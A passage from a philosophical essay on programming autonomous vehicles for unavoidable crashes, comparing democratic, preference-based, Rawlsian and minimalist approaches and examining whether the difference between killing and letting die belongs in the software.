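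This helps Keeling against anyone who thinks that preferences alone determine the answer, but it is less clear that Himmelreich thinks so. He used the words "social choice", which suggest Keeling's reading, but in the next sentence he called for "a kind of compromise". People who compromise do more than submit rankings. They can explain their reasons, change their minds, give way on one issue to gain on another, and invent new options. The supporters of policies A, B and C might all agree to lower speeds near crossings, so that fewer emergencies arise. Arrow's framework takes the options and rankings as given, so it does not describe how they would reach this agreement. Showing that the moral design problem is not Arrow's problem therefore does not refute Himmelreich's proposal.

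Keeling anticipates part of this reply. He says Himmelreich's best response is to claim only that the problem has a social choice element, which Keeling accepts. They then disagree about how much the other elements matter, and these can include moral reasons for making one concession and not another.

A defender of democracy could also accept Keeling's point about immoral verdicts but deny that it changes what engineers should do, since a legitimate decision can bind people who think it mistaken. "Rejecting" a collective decision can mean judging it mistaken or refusing to carry it out. Suppose a legislature adopts policy C after a fair debate, and an engineer is convinced that B is right. She has good reason to criticise the law and campaign for its repeal, but it does not follow that she may secretly install B in a million cars. Her opponents are as sure of their view as she is of hers,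 and if everyone refused to carry out decisions they morally objected to, votes could not settle disagreements.

This reply is strong against the view that a moral argument entitles its author to overrule the public, but Keeling claims only that the moral reason has weight. A legislator who is still deciding how to vote cannot discover the right policy by asking how the vote will turn out, but can take the moral reason into account. Democratic authority also has limits. If the legislature required AVs to aim at a despised minority, few defenders of democracy would think that the engineer had to comply. It is hard to say exactly where, between ordinary mistakes and grave injustices, a decision stops being binding, and this depends on moral judgement too.

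### Giving preferences some weight

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair defend a middle position, that public preferences should count but not decide the matter alone. They developed it partly in reply to the philosopher John Harris, who dismissed the Moral Machine as "useless". Harris compared the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

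Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, grant that majorities can be wrong, but reply that individuals, including moral philosophers, can be wrong too. They cite research that found no level of expertise at which the order and wording of questions stop affecting people's moral judgements. If the majority's view had no decisive role in public morality, they argue, we could speak of a "tyranny of the (moral) few". They add that democracies already turn majority preferences into law, within constitutional limits, and see no good reason to treat moral preferences differently.

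They make an exception for majorities that turn against an identifiable minority. If 70 per cent of a population is elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly, the result deserves little respect. A society must also be able to dismiss a majority that would sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons.

In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair turn this position into a procedure. They adapt a method that Julian Savulescu and two other philosophers call *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. As Hölzer describes it in his review, policymakers first filter out preferences that reflect bias or badly designed surveys. They then assess how well each policy fits the remaining preferences and the leading moral theories. The better it fits each of these, the more support it has. If the result is unclear, human rights serve as a tie-breaker.

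They apply the procedure to age, on which the surveys conflict. Moral theories also disagree. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while utilitarians would favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. They then decide in favour of ignoring age because of the human right to equality.

Hölzer, who also works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, finds the procedure promising but incomplete because it does not specify how to balance preferences against moral theories when they conflict. Using human rights as a tie-breaker may count the same moral argument twice, as when both Kantian ethics and the law forbid discrimination. It can also rule out some policies without determining which of the others to adopt.

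Hölzer also questions a figure on which the book relies heavily. It comes from Bigman and Gray's second study, where 81.6 per cent of participants are said to have wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent to have wanted equal treatment. Hölzer suspects that these two numbers have been swapped, but the other results make this unlikely. In the first study, as Paulo and his co-authors report it, 39.7 per cent chose equal treatment on this question. The second study used less attractive wording for that option, and support for it fell on the question about age. A fall to 17.9 per cent here fits this pattern, while a rise to 81.6 per cent would be very strange.

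A deeper difficulty is that preferences might count for two different reasons, which support different procedures. They might be evidence of what is right, on the theory that many people's considered judgements are unlikely to be badly mistaken. Or people might be entitled to a say in the rules that bind them, whether or not their judgement is good. Paulo and Kirchmair's arguments draw on both ideas. Discarding preferences that come from bias or haste makes sense if preferences are evidence, but it is much harder to defend if people are entitled to a say, since citizens do not lose their vote by failing to think carefully.

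### Letting each owner choose

A society could also avoid a collective decision by leaving the choice to each car's user. In *The Ethical Knob*, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) imagine an AV with a control that its passenger sets before the journey. The settings range from giving priority to other people to giving priority to the car's passengers, with a middle setting that treats everyone's life as equally important. The manufacturer only has to make sure that the car does what the passenger has chosen.

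This clearly respects moral disagreement, and it answers the complaint that a programmer has made a life-and-death decision on the passenger's behalf. But the pedestrian whom the car hits has not chosen its setting, which is also a weakness of Himmelreich's suggestion that passengers set some driving parameters themselves.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that a free choice would be bad even for the people who make it. They think it would probably lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose that every year each resident of a city has a 1 in 100,000 chance of riding alone in an AV that will crash fatally unless it swerves into three people. She also has a 3 in 100,000 chance of being one of the three. Her yearly risk of death, per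 100,000, depends on her own setting and everyone else's:

| Her car's setting | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 3 | 0 |
| Minimise deaths | 4 | 1 |

A selfish resident is slightly safer if her own car protects her, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, they all face a risk of 3, compared with 1 if the law makes every car minimise deaths. So even she has reason to vote for a law that removes her freedom to choose.

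The argument assumes that people would use the knob selfishly, which fits the finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that most people would rather buy a car that protects them. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position, which is as doubtful here as it was in the German commission's comparison with vaccination. A resident who goes everywhere by car might be safer if all cars protected their passengers, so the law's supporters would have to appeal to fairness instead of her interests.

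The argument also doesn't establish which setting the law should require. In this example, the three people are safe unless the car swerves, so policies A and B both forbid the manoeuvre and produce the same low risk. But when a car is heading for three people and could swerve into one, policy A requires it to swerve and policy B forbids it. A resident who knew only that she was equally likely to be any of the four would choose A, but someone who thinks it worse to kill than to let die may not accept that her own odds should determine the choice.

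## Justifying a rule to people who disagree

However a society chooses a rule for AVs, some people will have to live with a rule they think is wrong. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a state can properly impose laws on citizens whose moral and religious views differ deeply. He thought the state had to offer reasons that reasonable people could accept whichever of these views they held, but did not have to show that any of the views was false.

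Rawls called such views *comprehensive doctrines*, meaning religions, philosophies and outlooks that cover much of what matters in life. *Reasonable pluralism* is the fact that free people who think carefully and in good faith still arrive at incompatible doctrines. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian might sit on a committee that must decide whether an AV should swerve into one person to save three. The utilitarian says it should, because fewer people would die, while the Kantian says it shouldn't, because the car would sacrifice one person for the others. Neither has missed a fact, and more discussion probably wouldn't bring them to agree.

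People with different moral views may still agree that a car must not expose a pedestrian to serious danger to save its passenger a few seconds. A Kantian thinks the pedestrian is not a mere means to the passenger's convenience, a utilitarian thinks the danger outweighs the delay, and a Christian thinks every life is sacred. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. It goes deeper than Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, because Rawls's citizens share principles of justice. It is also more stable than a truce. If cyclists and car makers settle on a passing distance only because neither side can get more at the moment, whichever side gains power will reopen the bargain. People who think the distance is fair have a reason to keep to it even if their side gains power.

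*Public reason* is the requirement that citizens and officials justify fundamental political decisions with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A legislator who wants AVs to slow down near schools can cite children's right to safety and the accident figures. She should not justify the law by her church's teaching or the principle of the greatest happiness, even if either is her own reason for supporting it.

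### Brändle and Schmidt's middle position

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, use these ideas to settle the dispute between Himmelreich and Keeling. They argue that because AVs can injure and kill people, a liberal democracy, which protects the rights to life and bodily integrity, has to regulate them. The regulations will also restrict what passengers, engineers and companies may do. Rules that affect basic rights must be legitimate, so the state must be able to justify them to every reasonable citizen. It cannot do that by appealing to a single comprehensive doctrine.

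Brändle and Schmidt think each philosopher is partly right. Himmelreich sees that disagreement matters, but one can read him as caring only whether people accept a rule, not whether it deserves acceptance. Keeling sees that a popular rule may be immoral, but he does not explain how to tell which moral distinctions are valid. Brändle and Schmidt worry that he would have to consult a doctrine such as utilitarianism to do this. This is a little unfair to him. He claims only that if killing is worse than letting die, AV software has a reason to reflect the difference, and people with many different doctrines believe it is worse.

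They propose that moral and political justification are a single process, which starts from moral commitments that reasonable citizens already share. The resulting answer is political because it relies on no one's private doctrine, and ethical because the shared commitments are moral. They note that Rawls called his own political conception of justice a moral conception.

The process is a form of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. It has four steps:

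1. Find out which relevant commitments reasonable citizens share. Surveys, existing law and philosophical work on trolley cases can all provide evidence.
2. Collect these commitments and work out different systems in which they would fit together.
3. Treat no commitment as immune to revision.
4. Adopt the most plausible system, and reopen the question when new arguments or experience call for it.

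Brändle and Schmidt mention a conflict between the right to mobility and the conviction that nobody may impose a serious health risk on someone else. Taken literally, the conviction would rule out cars, while an unlimited right to mobility would let an AV speed past a school. A system that allowed small risks if they were necessary for travel and fairly shared would preserve most of both principles.

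"Fairly shared" then has to be made specific. Suppose an AV can give a cyclist more room only by driving closer to a wall. The cyclist would suffer worse injuries in a collision than the car's user, and the car's user brings the dangerous speed and weight to the road. Both are reasons for the car to move towards the wall, and people can accept them without agreeing on a moral theory.

### Three rules put to the test

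A rule passes the test of public reason if someone can defend it without relying on a contested doctrine, and more than one rule may pass.

The German ban on weighting people by age or sex can be justified to people who disagree with it. A legislator can argue that men and women are equal citizens, so the state may not rank their lives, and that people do not lose any rights by growing old. But there is also a public argument for favouring the young. A rule that favours men never benefits women, but a rule that favours the young could benefit everyone at some stage of life, except people who were already old when the first AVs arrived. One needn't be a utilitarian to find this fair, so a mild preference for children might be justifiable too.

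The obvious defence of minimising deaths is utilitarian, but the rule can also be justified to people who reject utilitarianism, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive. That reason is enough when designers are choosing between two braking systems, but not when a car would have to swerve into a man on the pavement to save three people in the road, because he wants to stay alive too.

Rawls addressed such conflicts with the *original position*, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. They might well choose a rule of saving the greater number. However, Brändle and Schmidt decline to rely on this device, because it is an open empirical question whether the citizens of a particular society accept it. Without it, the rule seems to depend on the idea that the combined deaths of several people can outweigh the death of one, which Kantians dispute. Even a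 narrower rule, limited to people already in danger, divided the German ethics commission.

People don't need religious or Kantian doctrine to publicly defend a rule that prefers letting die to killing. They can live more securely if nobody may kill them to rescue others, and the law already draws a similar distinction between killing and letting die. A utilitarian could support the rule if she thought a society that followed it would be better off overall.

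Brändle and Schmidt list the difference between killing and letting die among the beliefs that citizens might share. They suggest that a society with enough shared beliefs might require an AV facing an unavoidable crash to keep its direction, unless it could significantly reduce the risk to the worst-off party. But this requirement again treats staying on course as letting people die, which is doubtful. Brändle and Schmidt also imagine a society that regards every automated decision about risk as killing. If its members also believed in an absolute duty not to treat anyone as an object, they might have to ban AVs altogether.

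People who agree that killing is worse may also disagree about how many lives would outweigh the difference. The public defence supports a pro tanto reason, which is all Keeling claims, but it does not give engineers a precise rule.

### Hard cases and unreasonable people

Critics of public reason object that it often isn't enough to reach a decision. For example, people can use public reasons to defend either of two opposed rules about age. In the case of the man on the pavement, both sides value life and personal security but weigh them differently.

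A defender can reply that public reason only has to narrow the options, and that people can then vote on the rules that remain. This reply is partly successful, since losing to a defensible rule is easier to accept than losing to a prejudice. But it leaves the hardest choices to a vote, with all the problems of combining preferences.

Brändle and Schmidt suggest that, as a stopgap, AVs could follow roughly the same rules as human drivers in societies whose members share few relevant beliefs. They are not enthusiastic about this, because traffic law relies on ideas such as "anticipatory driving" that engineers would find hard to turn into code. A society that settled for human rules would also miss the chance to adopt better ones that only machines can follow.

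Another objection concerns who counts as reasonable. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do, and they accept that others may disagree with them in good faith. Suppose a man thinks that anyone who crosses on a red light forfeits all protection. If rejecting equal protection is enough to make him unreasonable, then it is true only by definition that all reasonable people accept it. If he is reasonable, his rejection blocks the rule, and a few more people like him could leave almost nothing that all reasonable people agree on.

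The standard of reasonableness therefore shouldn't depend on anyone's view of AVs. One could ask the man whether he would accept his own rule on a day when his daughter had misread the signal. If he sincerely would, he is harsh but perhaps not unreasonable, and the others owe him an argument. Otherwise, he is demanding that others accept a rule he would reject for himself. He would keep his vote, his rights and the car's protection, but his objection would not show that the rule he objects to is unjustified.

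This standard is hard to apply because surveys include answers from people who are prejudiced or have not understood the question. Someone has to use moral judgement to decide which answers are evidence of a consensus among *reasonable* citizens.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a procedure with a filter of this kind. Paulo and Kirchmair later adapted the procedure, keeping its main stages of screening public preferences and comparing those that remain with leading moral theories. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, an individual usually works with her own judgements, whereas this procedure uses the public's.

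To screen the survey data, policymakers discard answers that depend on a question's wording or a passing mood, and check that the respondents understood the question and represent the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Experts and, where feasible, citizens' juries then help compare the remaining attitudes with moral theories. The more theories an attitude fits, the stronger its claim to shape policy. An attitude that most reasonable theories reject has no such claim, however popular it is. The resulting policy then goes through the normal democratic process.

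Policymakers can use a moral theory to rule out a public attitude, and they may give more weight to a theory that fits what the public thinks. But they do not revise the theories, as a philosopher seeking her own equilibrium between the two would, because they are looking for a defensible policy rather than the true theory.

Savulescu and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine's results, using three theories. One was contractualism, which they define as the view that the right rule is the one people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be, say, the passenger or the pedestrian.

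| | Number of lives | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public preference | Save more | Spare women | Spare the young |
| Kantian view | Do not trade some people off against others | Ignore | Ignore |
| Utilitarian view | Save more | Ignore | Spare the young |
| Contractualist view | Save more | Ignore | Probably spare the young if the gap is large |

They conclude that AVs should ignore sex, that there is a strong case for considering how many people would be saved, and that age needs further deliberation. In earlier research by one of them, participants chose which infants to save when there was not enough intensive care for all. Participants favoured the infant who would live longer if the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss if one would live to 40 and the other to 41. A policy might therefore count only large differences in age. In the same study, 107 of 109 participants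 chose to save five infants rather than toss a coin between the five and one other. This is good evidence that people care about numbers when deciding whom to rescue, but weak evidence that they would want a car to swerve into a bystander, because nobody in the study had to kill the one to save the five.

Counting how many theories support a rule makes sense only if the theories are reasonably independent, but Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite research in which people who did not know which position they would be in often chose much as utilitarians would. The two-to-one majority against the Kantian view is weaker evidence if utilitarianism and contractualism consider the number of people affected for nearly the same reason.

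Their screening was also too lenient. They judged the Moral Machine's data fairly robust, partly because users gave similar answers whether they relied on words or pictures. Yet Bigman and Gray found that, when given the option, most people wanted AVs to ignore sex. The mistake did no harm there, since all three theories reject weighting by sex. It matters more for age, where the theories disagree and public attitudes therefore have more influence.

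Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for dealing with a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. The belief that killing is worse than letting die appears to be one such intuition. They note that the public's preference for "doing nothing" fits the German commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people, but add that it might be mere bias towards the status quo. More surveys alone could not show whether it is a bias, because that depends on whether there is a good reason for the preference.

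Researchers are still developing the method. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums, whose results they think are often too coarse to capture people's reasons. Savulescu co-leads a national research programme in Singapore that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and includes AI among its subjects, according to a job announcement posted by Bauer (2026).

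### Political minimalism

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reject the search for a moral justification. They use a theory they call *political minimalism* to argue that many questions about AVs are political and not moral.

On this theory, a person faces a moral question when she asks what *she* should do about other people's interests, which she treats as mattering for their own sake. She faces a political question when she asks what *we* should do, given our ends and means. Suppose a passenger is late for a meeting and could pay to override some of her car's safety features. Whether she should pay is a moral question, but whether the law should let passengers do so is a political one. A lawmaker can consider the political question by herself, as long as she looks for an answer that serves the community's ends.

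The theory is minimal because it does not prescribe those ends. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that politics must first secure order, and others have given priority to freedom or welfare. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues leave each community to choose and rank its own ends, and judge its politics by how well it achieves them. For example, a community may want to save as many lives on the roads as it can. Protecting pedestrians is usually a good way to do this because they are more vulnerable. Parliament may therefore require AVs to give priority to pedestrians' safety. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues deny that this favours one group over another, since anyone may walk one day and travel by car the next.

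Lawmakers who follow this approach can override what people say they want from cars to serve ends those people care about more. If residents want AVs to drive faster but care more about survival than about saving time, a lawmaker could refuse the higher speed. Moral convictions matter in a similar, indirect way, because people want to preserve them as far as possible. The software might therefore distinguish killing from letting die because citizens believe in the difference, whether or not they are right, whereas Keeling holds that there is a reason to draw the distinction only if they are right.

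The drawback is that the theory provides no political grounds for criticising a community's ultimate ends. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that a community might rank individual freedom far above its members' security, as they think some communities do in their gun laws. They think the legislators' job is then to serve that ranking, not to start a moral debate. But if a community's settled ends included the dominance of one ethnic group, its legislators would have a political reason to make cars favour that group.

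They can still condemn such a law morally, because they hold that the moral and political perspectives each have priority from their own point of view. An official who has to approve the law then faces two verdicts. They say that the political perspective *ought* to take precedence in regulating AVs, but it is unclear whether this "ought" is political or moral. If it is political, it assumes the priority it is supposed to establish. If it is moral, the political perspective gets its authority from morality.

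### Whether the demand for compromise is itself moral

Disagreement does not by itself show what anyone should do, though people who want a political answer often argue that we should compromise because we disagree. If car makers and cyclists disagree about passing distances, the car makers could use their money and influence to win. One could argue that they should compromise instead because they owe the cyclists fair terms, but that is a moral claim, and the car makers might reject it.

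A similar objection appears in the wider debate about politics and morality. Williams wanted to distinguish political order from sheer domination, and his critics replied that he needed moral values such as freedom and equality to do so. According to Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, the philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller call this the "ethics first premise". The minimalists reply that whether such values are moral or political depends on the question people use them to answer. Equality is a moral value when I ask what I owe to others, and a political one when we ask how to achieve our common ends.

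The same reply can be made about compromise. Car makers and cyclists may both want a transport system that works, and constant conflict over the rules would prevent it. If so, they have a reason to compromise even if neither side thinks the other deserves it.

This shows that the demand for compromise can rest on something other than morality, but the community has this reason to compromise only while doing so serves its ends. If there are few cyclists and ignoring them does little harm to those ends, the reason may disappear, unless the community also values fairness to minorities. A cyclist who does not share the ranking of ends that puts her at risk could ask why that ranking should matter to her. Bermejo Luque (2024), one of the three minimalists, takes up a general version of this problem in *Williams for and Against. Politics as a Constitutively Normative Practice*, and accepts that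 a theory of politics as a separate domain must explain why what is politically good gives people reasons to act.

A follower of Rawls can concede that the demand for fair terms is moral, but reply that a state may rely on it because reasonable citizens share it. She then cannot dismiss an argument about AVs merely because it is moral. If someone argues that a car should not kill one person to save several, she has to consider whether the argument is sound and whether it would give those who disagree a reason they could accept.

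## The difference between killing and letting die, and the case for building it in

People who argue that a car should not kill one person to save several usually assume that killing is morally different from letting die. Keeling's case for building this distinction into AV software depends on exactly what the distinction is, and people easily confuse it with several others.

### What counts as killing

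Killing and letting die are the fatal forms of doing and allowing harm. In both, the agent could have prevented the death. The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, distinguishes them by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the death. A person is the agent of a death if she starts the fatal sequence or keeps it going. She allows the death if she could stop a sequence that began without her but lets it continue. If an AV drives into a cyclist and she dies, the AV has killed her. If a lorry is about to hit her and the AV could block it but stays out of the way, the AV lets her die.

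The distinction between killing and letting die does not match the one between acts and omissions. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, points out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than merely allowing it to go badly. An AV that fails to brake for a pedestrian likewise kills her, even though its speed and direction never change. It is also possible to let someone die by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a benefactor who phones her attorney to cancel a payment that would have kept a child from starving.

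The distinction between killing and letting die also differs from the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. A man who lets a child drown so that he can inherit her money intends her death but does not kill her. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd may kill a bystander without intending to. Some philosophers give special weight to intention and accept the *doctrine of double effect*, according to which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it intentionally.

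Foot once found the case for this doctrine conclusive but changed her mind. She imagines a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release deadly fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. His death would be only a side effect, yet it would still seem wrong to make the gas. She concludes that it matters more whether we injure people or fail to help them.

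An act can count as killing even if death was not certain to result. A woman who poisons her victim's meals kills him if he dies from the poison, even if he had a 20 per cent chance of surviving. The distinction between killing and letting die can therefore apply to an AV that only risks someone's life.

Under Kamm's *Principle of Permissible Harm*, as Keeling explains it, killing one person may be justified if he dies as part of the same event that saves a larger number, but not if killing him is merely a means to saving them. Turning a runaway trolley away from five people saves them, and the same turn kills the one person on the side track. If a man is pushed off a bridge instead, the five are saved only when his body stops the trolley, so killing him is a means to saving them.

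Suppose a runaway lorry is heading for five people. Kamm's principle might allow an AV to nudge the lorry onto a side road where it will kill one person, but not to knock a cyclist into the lorry's path to stop it. The AV would kill someone in both cases.

### Trolley Driver and Transplant

In Foot's best-known example, now called *Trolley Driver*, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could stop a mob from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that philosophers soon replaced the judge with the surgeon from the transplant case, now known as *Transplant*. Most people think that the driver may steer towards the one man but the surgeon must not kill his patient.

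Foot explains these verdicts with two kinds of duty. A *negative duty* is a duty to refrain from something harmful, such as killing or robbing, and a *positive duty* is a duty to help. The driver will kill either one man or five, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The surgeon can choose between killing one patient, which breaks a negative duty, and letting five die, which breaks a positive one. Negative duties are usually stronger, so the surgeon must not kill the patient. Keeling argues that if this is the best explanation, there is good reason to make AVs sensitive to the difference between killing and letting die.

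Thomson's switch case is a problem for this explanation. The bystander is not driving the trolley, so if he does nothing, he only lets the five die. Yet the usual verdict is that he may turn it. Foot replies that the bystander diverts an existing threat instead of creating a new one. Similarly, she thinks we may divert a flood to an area with fewer people, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people.

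Thomson gave up the usual verdict that a bystander may turn the trolley. She argued that few of us would turn it on ourselves, so we are not entitled to turn it on a stranger. Kamm still thinks the bystander may turn it, but denies that this makes killing and letting die equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her variation, in which there are five people on each track and the bystander clearly ought not to turn the trolley. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it would not matter what he did.

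### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling offers a case closer to real traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the rider will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the AV accelerates into the rider, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the AV to brake, because requiring it to intervene and kill the rider would be too demanding.

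He uses the case against Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. If harm were *all* that mattered, the AV would have to ram the rider. This is a good objection to the view that only harm matters, but it is a little unfair to these three researchers, since a main goal need not be the only one.

The case is also less clear than it looks. Ramming the rider might injure the AV's passengers, which is a separate reason against it. The rider is the danger to the crowd, and Kamm, as Lillehammer quotes her, is concerned with a limit on harming people who are *not* threats. Someone might therefore think ramming is permissible too, and Keeling does not argue that it is wrong.

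Two stories from Foot isolate the distinction better. In the first, rescuers are hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the rising tide. They hear of another man in danger elsewhere but have no time to save him as well. In the second, the man is trapped on the narrow road ahead. He is in no danger unless they drive over him, but if they stop, the five will drown. Foot thinks the rescuers may leave him to die in the first story but may not drive over him in the second. His death would not help them in either story, so the difference cannot be that they would be using him. The same question would arise if an AV were driving the jeep.

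Keeling's argument can be set out in steps, with one assumption made explicit:

1. Other things being equal, killing a person is harder to justify than letting a person die.
2. Some of the actions open to AVs would kill people, and others would let people die.
3. If a difference between actions affects whether they are morally permissible, there is a pro tanto reason for the software that chooses between them to reflect it.
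4. So there is a pro tanto reason for AV software to reflect the difference between killing and letting die.

None of these steps relies on public opinion, and step 1 could be true even if most people rejected it. Step 3 assumes that a moral difference between human acts still matters when a machine carries them out. The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that whether it does depends partly on norms that have not yet been established.

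### Whether killing is worse in itself

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked step 1 with two cases that differ only in whether the agent kills. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him back under if necessary.

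Rachels argues that if letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could offer at least a weak defence by saying that he only stood there, but that this is no defence. Rachels thinks killing seems worse because most of the killers we hear about are murderers with terrible motives, while most of the people we hear about letting others die are doctors with humane motives.

In *An Irrelevant Consideration*, Tooley defends a similar view with his *moral symmetry principle*. Roughly, starting a process that leads to a harm is no worse than deliberately failing to stop such a process, provided that the motive is the same and nothing else of moral importance differs. He imagines a machine that contains two children, John and Mary. If you push a button, John dies and Mary lives; otherwise, Mary dies and John lives. Tooley thinks tossing a coin would be best, and that if this is impossible, it makes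 no difference whether you push the button.

Tooley accepts that killing is *usually* worse than letting die, but attributes this to other factors. Killers tend to have worse motives, saving a life is often a greater burden than refraining from taking one, and someone you fail to rescue may survive anyway. Tooley does not discuss what this implies for AVs. A car has no motives, and its software can take burdens and probabilities into account directly. If Tooley is right, there would be no further reason for a program that estimated these correctly to avoid killing more than letting die, and an extra penalty for killing would count the same factors twice.

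In one of several replies to Rachels and Tooley, Foot agrees that Jones is as bad as Smith, but only because charity and the special care we owe to children give Jones a duty to save the boy. A good enough reason not to help can override such a duty. The rescuers may therefore leave one man to die because they have to save five, but they may not drive over him to reach the five.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Warren Quinn argued that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is without a justification. It takes less to justify the police entering your home without permission than to justify a neighbour doing so, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, killing may need a stronger justification than letting die, even if Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally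 bad. This account suits AVs because designers need to know which manoeuvres a car may make, not how much to blame the car.

Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equivalent. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Many people who agree with her about killing and letting die may find this case hard to judge, so Quinn's reply is more secure.

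Kagan's work supports both sides. He argued that Rachels's inference relies on the mistaken assumption that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount of good or bad to an act. A factor might instead work more like multiplication, where doubling a number makes no difference if the number is zero. The distinction between killing and letting die could then matter in some situations but not others.

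But Kagan also challenged defenders of the distinction to define it in a way that matches our judgements and explains why it should matter. We can't tell killing from letting die just by checking whether the victim would have lived had the agent never existed. Kagan gives the counterexample of a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king merely lets him die. The test would fail for AVs too, since a car that fatally hits a pedestrian has killed her even if the car behind would otherwise have done so.

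Foot's account of fatal sequences handles both examples, but it doesn't answer Kagan's question of why it should matter who started a sequence. Quinn offered a deeper reason. If others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over his body, which then seems to belong to the community. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't show why we should protect people from harm in particular, since we could also give a man special rights over the upper half of his body.

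Woollard tries to complete Quinn's argument. Someone who harms me intrudes on what is mine, and so does a rule that I must always help, because it puts my body and property at other people's disposal. So for my body to be mine, others must not harm it, and I must sometimes be free not to use it for their benefit. This is a plausible answer to Howard-Snyder, and it gives step 1 some support that does not depend on reactions to trolley cases.

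Rachels and Tooley therefore show that killing is not always worse than letting die, but not that the difference never matters. Tooley's challenge is strongest when one life is at stake on each side and no one has a special claim to help.

### What a moving car can let happen

Step 2 is true, but it applies to fewer situations than the literature on AV dilemmas suggests. In most of these dilemmas, the car is heading for one group of people and could swerve into another. The danger comes from the car's own movement, so it kills whichever group it hits, as in Trolley Driver. Quinn's view supports this. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the track, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills, because the train continues in order to serve his purpose. An AV that stays on course to complete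 a journey is in much the same position.

If a car must kill either one person or five, Foot's explanation implies that it should kill the one. Building in the distinction between killing and letting die would therefore often lead to the same decision as minimising deaths. The distinction also makes little difference at an ordinary crossing, where the risk to the pedestrian again comes from the car.

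A car whose brakes have failed may seem an exception, since nobody can stop the events it set in motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a woman has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. If she stays silent, she allows her earlier act to become a killing. This seems worse than letting a stranger die, because she ought to warn him even if she could save five drowning people instead. But it seems less bad than killing someone now, because she may not drive over an unconscious man to deliver her warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea.

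If failing to swerve were like failing to warn, swerving into one person to spare five would be harder to justify. But Trolley Driver is a closer comparison, because the driver and the AV both redirect a danger they already pose, whereas the poisoner would create a second one.

Letting die is a real option mainly when the danger comes from outside the car:

| Situation | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
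| A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd | Ram the rider | Brake and let the rider hit the crowd |
| An oncoming lorry threatens the AV's passengers | Escape onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian | Brake and take the impact |
| A runaway vehicle is heading for five people | Push it towards one person | Keep clear |
| A passenger needs urgent treatment | Drive over someone trapped on the road | Stop, although the passenger will die |
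| An injured person is lying beside the road | Not an option the AV has any reason to consider | Drive on without getting help |

The oncoming lorry is probably the most important of these, because an AV is much more likely to take evasive action than to ram a stranger. A manufacturer might argue that it owes its passengers special protection. But Foot argues that even parents, who have the strictest kind of duty to feed their children, may not commit murder to do so. If she is right, even a strong duty to passengers does not justify killing a pedestrian to save them.

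Some cases are hard to classify as killing or letting die. Suppose an AV has stopped behind a fallen cyclist and is shielding her from traffic. If it drives away and another car hits her, it has removed a barrier to a danger that it did not create. For the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the classification depends on who provided the protection and whether it needed continued help to work. On his view, the AV lets her die, because it provided the protection and had to stay to maintain it. If it instead dragged away a concrete barrier that someone else had put there, it would kill her. Other philosophers classify all such cases as killing, as letting die, or as something in between.

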